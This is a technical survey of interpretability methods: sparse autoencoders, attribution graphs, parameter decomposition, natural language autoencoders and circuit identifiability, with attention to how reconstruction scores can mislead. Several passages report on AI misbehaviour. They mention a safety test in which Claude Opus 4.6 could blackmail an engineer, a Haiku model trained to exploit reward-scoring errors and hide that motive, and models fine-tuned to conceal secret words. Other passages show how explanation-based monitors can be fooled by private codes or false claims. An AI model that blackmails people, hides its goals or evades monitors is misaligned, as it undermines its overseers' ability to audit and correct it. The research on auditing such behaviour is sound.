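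An SAE's size also affects how many of its features reappear when it is retrained with a different seed. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a 15-feature SAE five times, and an average of 93% of the features matched between runs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92% matched with 512 features, 87% with 4,096 and 55% with 32,768, although the largest SAE also had more active features per token. However, Gerasimov and colleagues found that as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% for layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% for layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

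Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful division of activation space, not a list of the features a model truly uses. Song and colleagues reply that such a division is much more useful if other researchers can reproduce it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, recommends that researchers report seed stability alongside reconstruction loss. Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one to suit the task, but offer no method for finding the right size.

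## What dictionaries and attribution graphs leave unexplained

A sparse autoencoder can learn the same features in every run and still leave out part of what a model represents. Researchers can measure how much it leaves out by subtracting its reconstruction from the original activation at a given layer and token. A large remainder, or residual, shows that the autoencoder missed something there, but not what the missing part represents or whether the autoencoder explained the rest correctly.

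### Variance explained and loss recovered

For activations x with mean x̄ and reconstructions x̂, the fraction of variance explained is

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Many papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 1 − FVE. Both measures weight a direction by how much the activations vary along it, whether or not the model uses that direction.

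Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first has a variance of 99 and no effect on the output. The second, b, is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1, and the model answers "yes" with probability σ(4b). The correct answer is "yes" when b is 1 and "no" when b is −1. A dictionary that recovers the first coordinate exactly and always sets the second to zero has an FVE of 99%. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 98% with the original activation and 50% with this reconstruction. A dictionary that keeps only the second coordinate has an FVE of 1% and leaves the output unchanged.

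To catch such cases, researchers insert the reconstruction into the model in place of the activation and measure the rise in the model's prediction loss. In the example, the loss rises from 0.02 to 0.69. They often convert the rise into a percentage:

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L_model)

L_model is the model's normal loss, and L_SAE is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation. L₀ is the loss after a cruder intervention; *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the activation with zeros. In the example, zeros would also give a loss of 0.69, so the dictionary recovers none of the loss despite its FVE of 99%.

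The percentage can look reassuring if the cruder intervention is very damaging. If zeros raise the loss from 3 to 13 and an SAE raises it to 3.5, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss, but a rise of 0.5 is large for a language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding scale. It reports the share of training computation the original model had used when its loss was at the raised level. For the paper's small language model, a rise from 2.71 to 2.84 corresponds to only 27% of the computation. The paper cites an earlier figure of 10% for an SAE with 16 million features at a single layer of GPT-4.

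Average loss can still hide rare failures, and unusual tokens can distort the FVE. If one activation in 1,000 is 100 times as long as the others, a dictionary that reconstructs only that one has an FVE of about 91%. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) excludes tokens with extremely long activations, almost all of which are the first token of a text, from both training and evaluation. FVE figures from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both report which tokens they excluded.

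*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested whether reconstruction quality predicts how well features account for behaviour. It compared six SAEs at one point in Gemma-3 1B on three tasks, including copying and subject–verb agreement. Reconstruction error, measured as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), had rank correlations of only −0.11 to 0.03 with two kinds of error in predicting the features' joint effects. A measure of how well the features' effects combine correlated more strongly, at 0.20 to 0.43.

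### The dark matter of sparse autoencoders

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the reconstruction errors x − x̂ of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. For each SAE, they fitted the linear map B that best predicts the error from the activation x. If an SAE drops a direction altogether, as in the two-coordinate example, the error is a linear function of the activation and B predicts it perfectly. If an SAE represents a direction only above some threshold, B predicts only part of the error.

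The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A separate linear probe predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. The cosine between the predicted error and the activation was only about 0.5. The two would point in the same direction if the error were predictable only because SAEs make their reconstructions too short, by about 10% in this case.

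The fit divides each activation into three parts:

x = x̂ + Bx + nonlinear error

With the number of active features held fixed, wider dictionaries had less total error, and the linear part of that error was smaller. The nonlinear part shrank somewhat in other layers, but in the middle layers it stayed about the same size even when the dictionary grew by orders of magnitude. If the middle-layer trend continues, adding features will never remove the nonlinear part there. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

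Engels and colleagues suspect that features the SAE has yet to learn lie mainly in the linear part. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part did only slightly worse, leaving 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were slightly less interpretable. Both parts contributed to the rise in loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part also affects the model's performance. A better procedure for choosing the active features cut the total error by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part.

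*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the analysis with SAEs trained only on clinical text. These SAEs had smaller errors than general-purpose SAEs for the same model, Gemma-2-9B, and a larger share of their remaining error was nonlinear. This fits the suspicion about unlearned features, because a dictionary trained on one subject has room for more of that subject's features.

Some variation may be impossible for any sparse method to capture. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simplified TopK SAE with orthogonal features. If variation spreads evenly over n directions and only K features can be active, the SAE recovers at most about K log(n)/n of it. With K = 50 and n = 4,096, that is roughly 10%. The same SAE easily recovers a concept with one strong direction. A large residual can therefore come from missing concepts or from diffuse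 variation that no short list of features would capture, and its size alone doesn't distinguish the two.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

SAEs describe activations at one point in a model. To trace how a model gets from a prompt to its next word, researchers at Anthropic developed attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. Each layer of a language model contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The method has five steps:

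1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is the replacement model.
3. For one prompt, calculate the difference between each real MLP output and its reconstruction, and add it back as a fixed error term. Fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values too.
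4. Draw a graph whose nodes are the input tokens, active features, error terms and possible output tokens. An edge from a feature is the feature's activation times its connection weight to the target, which gives its direct linear effect.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

After the third step, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence for the explanation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same approach, points out that the match holds only for the given input.

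Without the error terms, the replacement model matches the original much less closely. Anthropic's largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which were limited to cases where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. A transcoder with 30 million features for the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%.

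Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. In one example, a user scrambled the spelling and capitals in a request for malware, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. The diagnostic worked well here, since it showed which part of the prompt the explanation failed to cover.

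### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores summarise how much of a graph depends on error nodes. To compute them, researchers first take the absolute value of every edge weight and scale the weights entering each node so they add up to one. The strength of a path is the product of its scaled edge weights, and one node's influence on another is the total strength of all paths between them.

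- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from input tokens instead of error nodes.
- The completeness score is the share of a node's direct input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, averaged over the features and the output. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.

Consider a chain in which a token activates feature 1, feature 1 activates feature 2, and feature 2 produces the output. Errors supply 20% of the input to each feature and 10% of the input to the output. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.58. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1, feature 2 a weight of 0.9 and feature 1 a weight of 0.72:

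(1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.72 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.9 + 0.72) = 0.84

Errors accumulate along a path, so the replacement score penalises longer paths more. This probably explains a comparison by Ameisen and colleagues on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The graph built with a cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the replacement score fell to 0.37, while the completeness score barely changed, at 0.78. Separate transcoders tend to give longer paths because each layer needs its own feature to pass the same information along.

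Zhuo and colleagues report averages over 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B-Base, using four types of cross-layer transcoder that differ in the rule that determines which features are active.

| Type | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
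| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even in the best case, 38% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes, although the completeness score is above 0.9. JumpReLU has the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which create more paths through the graph. A researcher could therefore raise the replacement score by allowing more active features, but the graph would be harder to read.

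The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) varied greatly between layers. With ten active features in every layer, it was 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last layer. The average of 27% understates the error in the middle layers, where reconstruction is worst. Doubling the number of features lowered the average FVU by about 11%. At that rate, halving the FVU would take about 76 times as many features.

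Using absolute values can make a graph look less complete than it is. If two error nodes push a feature equally hard in opposite directions, their effects cancel, but both still count towards the influence of errors.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one successful case, features for a rhyming word were active before Haiku began the line that ended with it. They found such features in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

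### Small residuals and wrong explanations

Attribution graphs omit some steps without creating any error nodes. The method takes the attention patterns from the original model and doesn't explain how they arose. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the word appeared earlier, but it omits the main step, in which attention selected that word because it followed "Aunt". The same gap appears when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph traces the answer "B" to features marking the correct option, but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

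Very different sets of features can give the same perfect reconstruction, so a residual of zero doesn't show that an SAE has the right ones. Removing a feature can reveal the problem, as a proof in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows for activations along a single direction v. For example, two features can point 80° away from v on opposite sides, so that their components perpendicular to v cancel when both are active. Removing one raises the squared error from zero to more than eight times the squared length of the activation.

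Transcoders have a similar weakness, because they can learn to reproduce a model's outputs without learning how the model computes them. An article from the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, illustrates this with a model that computes the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If one value of x recurs often in the training data, a transcoder might use a feature that recognises this value and outputs the stored answer. The output would be correct for that value, but the transcoder would not have computed an absolute value.

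Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps in a model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* trained them on a small model of Boolean logic whose circuit was known. The transcoders rewrote computations with several steps as sums of one-step computations. Suppose a model first checks whether A and B are both true, and then whether C is true. A single early feature could detect all three and write the answer directly to a later layer. The reconstruction would be accurate and the graph simpler, but the graph would omit the intermediate check of A and B.

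Researchers therefore need to test the explained part separately. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the original model and the replacement model with its error terms. The resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but this declined over further layers. Larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction errors but showed signs of slightly worse agreement in this test. The influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model.

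Lindsey and colleagues conclude that if their method found no problem in a model, this would justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

### Residuals in parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, demonstrated a version on small models. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues extended it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces plus a residual Δ:

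W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece reads from one direction, v, and writes to another, u. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 were active at each token. A second network estimates how important each piece is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a piece's importance is g, multiplying the piece by any number between g and 1 should leave the output almost unchanged. The residual Δ's importance is always zero.

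The table shows the model's loss under several interventions, all of which remove Δ. The last column gives the share of training computation the original model had used when it had the same loss.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
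| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The residual weights, Δ, account for little of the loss. Most of it comes from weakening or removing pieces that the method rates as less important for a particular input. The size of Δ alone would therefore make the decomposition look better than it is.

Bushnaq and colleagues say good reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful decomposition. VPD adds a harder test, in which an optimiser searches for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unimportant pieces. The test can expose two pieces that cancel each other, because removing both might have no effect while removing only one would change the output. The two leaning features in the earlier example would fail this kind of test.

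The decomposition passes the test only when the search is short. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and altered models, which is zero when the outputs are identical. It was 0.8 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. They argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but the result after 20 steps is weak evidence about the worst case.

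## Text explanations of activations checked by reconstruction

Reconstruction can also test explanations written in English. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), in which one language model describes an activation in a few sentences and another rebuilds the activation from the description alone. An accurate reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation. In later experiments, some reconstructions were accurate even though most of the statements in the text were false.

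### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It starts with a target model, which stays fixed, and adapts two copies of it:

- The activation verbalizer receives a prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The researchers insert the activation h where one token of the prompt would go, and the verbalizer writes an explanation z.
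- The activation reconstructor contains only the target model's layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z, and a learned map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate ĥ.

The verbalizer initially writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a token, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text cut off at random points and summarised what a language model "must be thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. Opus 4.5 saw only the text, so its summaries were guesses about the target model. After the warm start, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

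Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for explanations that allow a good reconstruction:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns at the same time to predict the activations from the explanations, using ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. The FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps and reached 0.6 to 0.8 in NLAs for three Claude models.

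The method scales all activations to length one, so the score depends only on direction. If h and ĥ have a cosine of 0.9, the squared error is 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. If the mean activation has a length of 0.6, the variance around it is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, and an average error of 0.2 gives an FVE of 1 − 0.2/0.64, or about 0.69.

The reward doesn't require an explanation to be true or even readable. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To check the finished NLAs for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. This check doesn't show whether the explanations are true, because a paraphrase of a false sentence is also false.

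### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers plain-English questions about a model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes it as a fine-tuned copy of the model under study that receives the activations along with the question. For example, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to test whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. It puts the two options in both orders, in case the oracle favours the one named last.

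Oracles learn from questions with known answers, such as questions about a hidden instruction in the prompt. They don't rebuild the activation, so their answers have no reconstruction score. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) point out that the answers also come without a measure of confidence, and they compare five ways to estimate one, using models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. If an auditor can list the possible words, having the oracle score each one works best. If the auditor has a set of cases with known answers, a rescaled probability works as well as sampling twenty answers. An auditor who doesn't know what a model might be hiding may have neither a list of possible words nor a set of known cases.

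In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) identify hallucination and vagueness as important problems. They also say oracles are hard to evaluate because of text inversion, in which an oracle recovers the input text from the activation and answers from that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording a question changed the oracles' scores by about 10%. When asked about a model's response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a motive involving memorable brand names.

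Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to unprompted explanations. If a researcher asks whether a model represented the user as Russian, an oracle can produce a plausible answer from the question alone, while an NLA receives no such cue. But a researcher can't direct an NLA to a particular property, and its explanation may leave that property out.

### False claims in NLA explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often the Opus 4.6 NLA confabulates by having Claude Haiku 4.5 split the NLA's explanations into claims and check each one against the text the target model had read. The text was less likely to support more specific claims.

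| Type of claim | Example | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty. | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong. | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation. | 24% |

Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For example, one explanation named a Joseon chronicle when the text discussed Korean historical records without mentioning that chronicle. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as FVE rose.

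Deleting a claim from an explanation and rebuilding the activation from the remaining text gives some indication of whether the claim is true. On average, deleting true claims raised the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims.

In practice, the researchers use repetition to judge which claims to trust. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim about the final token's activation also appeared in the explanations for earlier tokens. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers, therefore recommends reading explanations for their themes and checking the findings with independent methods.

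However, explanations of neighbouring tokens aren't independent evidence, because the tokens' activations come from almost the same text and the same verbalizer describes them all. A bias from the warm start could therefore produce the same false claim at each token. The test also covered only claims about the input text. Repetition may be a less reliable guide to claims about what a model believes or plans, which nobody can check against a transcript.

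An explanation can also omit something that the model has plainly represented. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, and in some transcripts it wrote that the scenario seemed to be a test. The researchers applied the NLA to 50 random tokens from each response. The explanations mentioned a test in fewer transcripts than the model did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. But even the explanations for tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

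### An NLA started on false statements

The warm start uses another model's guesses, so false guesses might lead to false explanations. An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B tested this with Anthropic's published code, changing only what Claude wrote for the warm start.

Reinforcement learning quickly removed irrelevant material. In one version, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared from the explanations within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage in throughout each summary. The share of explanations mentioning Carthage fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so words that didn't help with reconstruction left less room for others.

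False statements about the text were much harder to remove. In this version, Claude had to identify what mattered in each snippet and then write false statements related to it. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 checked the NLA's claims about 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit to partly true ones. In the table, "plausible" means true of the text, because nobody knows which claims are true of Qwen's internal processing.

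| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same FVE, although the normal one made about ten times as many plausible claims. The normal NLA's claims also became less plausible as its FVE rose, which is worrying on its own. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, cites the experiment as evidence that training for reconstruction doesn't by itself produce explanations that a reader can accept without checking.

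One of the two explanations the experimenters suggest is that a few true elements carry most of the information. Claude usually quoted the end of the snippet correctly, even when told to make every statement false. The last paragraph of an NLA explanation describes the final token, and earlier work found that removing this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two hardly affects it. An NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67.

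The other explanation is that the false claims vary with the text in a way the reconstructor can learn. If passages about exercise regularly lead to false claims about exercise books, the reconstructor can still infer the topic from those claims. Both explanations could be correct.

The experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration. Its best NLA made far fewer plausible claims than the NLA for Opus 4.6, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. But the Opus NLA had a lower FVE (0.61), so the NLA with the higher FVE isn't always the more truthful one.

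### Flipping one claim at a time

A score for a whole explanation can hide which claims contribute to it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tests claims individually by replacing one with a false alternative and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. The test uses a rescaled cosine:

r = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations from other texts. If the floor is 0.5 and an explanation gives a cosine of 0.92, r is 0.84. If flipping a claim in the explanation lowers the cosine to 0.91, r falls to 0.82. A claim counts as grounded if flipping it lowers r by more than a chosen threshold, so this claim would not count as grounded with a threshold of 0.05.

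Dingeto applied the test to 1,517 specific claims from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The explanations had a high average r of 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05 (4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10). The reconstruction remained accurate after paraphrasing but became much less accurate when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends on the general subject of the text.

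The true share of grounded claims is probably higher, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Many details may also be missing from the activation itself. A linear probe recovered specific facts with about 6% chance-corrected accuracy, compared with about 18% for the general subject.

A grounded claim isn't necessarily true. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose facts were known exactly, and in all five standard runs the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes. For instance, a verbalizer might write "red" whenever an object is blue, and the reconstructor learn to read "red" as blue. Changing "red" to another color would then make the reconstruction worse, even though the claim is false.

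An independently trained reconstructor can expose such codes. When Dingeto used one, the share of grounded claims in the coded positions fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims remained grounded. This control distinguishes a private code from information that other readers can use, but only if the reconstructor has never trained with the verbalizer.

Someone who can edit an explanation can also make a false claim hard to detect from the reconstruction score. On versions of the small model Pythia-160M, Dingeto replaced a true word with whichever false word gave the best reconstruction. This removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a false word. Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model so that linear probes can read chosen facts from its activations. The probes could then detect most of the false words, but only for the chosen facts and only in a model trained this way.

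### Telling a true account from a false one

A monitor who reads an explanation needs to reject false accounts of what the model represented. NLA training never compares accounts, and Denamganaï proves that a reconstruction score can't be used to tell whether an explanation supports the right one. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "rewarded" and "penalised" everywhere, and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation. The reconstruction is unchanged, but an ordinary reader gets the opposite meaning. Any reversible change of vocabulary has the same effect on the score, as in the earlier example of the two autoencoders for speech and music. The warm start steers the NLA towards ordinary English, but the score doesn't measure whether the words keep their ordinary meanings.

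Denamganaï also tested released NLAs on real conversations. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as what the user asked for, and up to eight rivals that each changed one or two of its claims. Another language model read the NLA explanation and picked the account that the explanation supported. The score is the share of rivals that the true account beats, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. An easier version used true accounts of other conversations as rivals.

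The true account may be recognizable from its wording alone, so Denamganaï repeated each test with evidence from the wrong conversation and used the resulting score as a floor. The gain is how much the right evidence raises the score above this floor, as a fraction of the increase needed for a perfect score. The table gives the results for 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Evidence | Score against other conversations | Score against altered accounts | Floor for altered accounts | Gain for altered accounts |
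|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |
| NLA explanation | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% |
| Activation, read by a linear probe | 0.857 | 0.658 | 0.586 | 17.3% |

The explanations usually identified the right conversation but were little help in rejecting false accounts of it. The gain was 26% with an NLA for Gemma-3-12B and 19% with an activation oracle for the same model. The oracle received only the request "Describe this text" and might have done better if asked directly about the accounts.

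Private codes don't explain the failure. A reconstructor trained for Gemma judged accounts from Qwen's explanations as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did. Gemma's own reconstructor had an advantage with Gemma's explanations when the accounts kept their original wording, which suggests some private conventions, but it still discriminated poorly.

The probe's low gain leaves open whether the missing details were in the activation at all. In another experiment, the activation contained information that the explanations left out. Denamganaï gave Qwen and Gemma multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and used runs without the hint to find out whether it had changed the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little about its influence.

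### Identifying an activation and describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the problem lies in what reconstruction measures. Their example is an explanation with two parts. The first part, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", identifies the activation. The second part, that the activation is the model deciding to soften bad news, characterises it by describing what it does. If the first part already gives the reconstructor everything it needs, deleting the second part or replacing it with a false one won't change the score.

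The characterising part of an explanation can sometimes affect the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld argue that even then, it gets credit for moving the estimate closer to the activation, not for being true, so a false statement that moves the estimate equally close gets the same credit. They compare this to a witness whose description is good enough for the police to pick a suspect out of a lineup but doesn't establish what the suspect did on the night in question.

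They contrast reconstruction with interventions. In earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5, Lindsey and colleagues found a "Texas" feature that was active when the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Replacing it with a feature for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. If the account of the feature's role had been wrong, this test could have shown it.

### Explanations as hypotheses

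Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present NLAs as a convenient way to generate hypotheses, which researchers then check with other methods. They don't treat a high FVE as proof that an explanation is true. On this view, a tool that often gets details wrong can still be valuable if it helps researchers decide where to look and the later checks are reliable.

The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 looked at cases where early versions of the model answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In one transcript, NLA explanations referred to Russian before the prompt reached the word "vodka", the most plausible clue. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly named the language of the answer well before the answer used it, while references to other foreign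 languages stayed near zero.

Because the references were persistent and often came before any plausible clue, the researchers suspected faulty fine-tuning data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers later found training data that matched this description. It supported their hypothesis whether or not the individual explanations were accurate, but it doesn't show that the model believed the user was Russian.

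NLAs also helped auditing agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its responses and to conceal this motive. Without access to the training data, the agents found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, according to Anthropic. The NLA read activations from just before the middle of the model. Explanations from a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the underlying motive, so an auditor using only that layer could have missed it.

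Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that NLAs can reliably recover simple content. They combined activations for words in analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and gave the result to the verbalizer. Across four models, 80% to 87% of explanations contained the expected word ("queen" in this example), and the subtracted word almost never appeared. The NLAs also revealed the secret word in most of the models that had learned to conceal one. However, these tests check for one prominent word, and finding it doesn't show that the rest of the sentence is correct.

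Šekrst and Geld accept that NLAs can generate hypotheses, but reply that the checks are missing where auditors most need them. For evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tests with real use, steered the model towards or away from awareness, and made test prompts more realistic. The NLA's measurements changed as expected. This shows that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but it could be a belief about being tested or a response to artificial wording or a benchmark's format.

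They propose separating identifying statements from characterising ones in reports, and marking the characterising ones as hypotheses until an intervention supports them. The reconstructor can help with such interventions. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit-related words in the explanation to mouse-related ones, reconstructed activations from the original and edited explanations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then switched to a mouse-related rhyme about half the time.

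This result could simply mean that the added vector promoted the word "mouse". A second experiment avoids that problem. Its system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, although the edit didn't mention any particular answer. Šekrst and Geld suggest testing characterising statements the same way. If editing a statement doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support that statement. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can steer with the difference and see whether the model behaves as the statement predicts.

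## How many circuits fit the same behaviour

A circuit is a more precise explanation than a sentence about an activation, because it specifies which parts of a network produce a behaviour, and researchers can run those parts in isolation. Very different circuits can still pass the same test. Thousands of explanations can fit perfectly in networks small enough for researchers to check every candidate. Language models are too large for that, but repeated searches often return circuits that share few connections.

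### Two strategies and their scores

Some researchers find a circuit first and then work out what its parts compute. They judge the circuit by its error, which is how often its answer differs from the whole network's. Others start with an algorithm and look for activations that act as its intermediate variables. They use interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which measures how often swapping those activations between inputs produces the output the algorithm predicts.

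XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR computes p, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and q, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1. It outputs 1 when p and q are both 1. To test whether a certain neuron stores p, a researcher runs the network on the input (1, 0), where p is 1, and copies the neuron's value into a run on (0, 0), where p is 0. The same swap in the algorithm changes its output from 0 to 1, so if the neuron stores p, the network's output should change too. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the two outputs agree after the swap. XOR has four possible inputs and therefore 16 ordered pairs.

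### Counting every explanation in a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits with no error. To interpret a circuit, they chose a cut-off for each neuron that separates 0 from 1, and a logic gate that fits the resulting values. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. They also tried to map algorithms onto the network. They tried only two, but both fitted, and they found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

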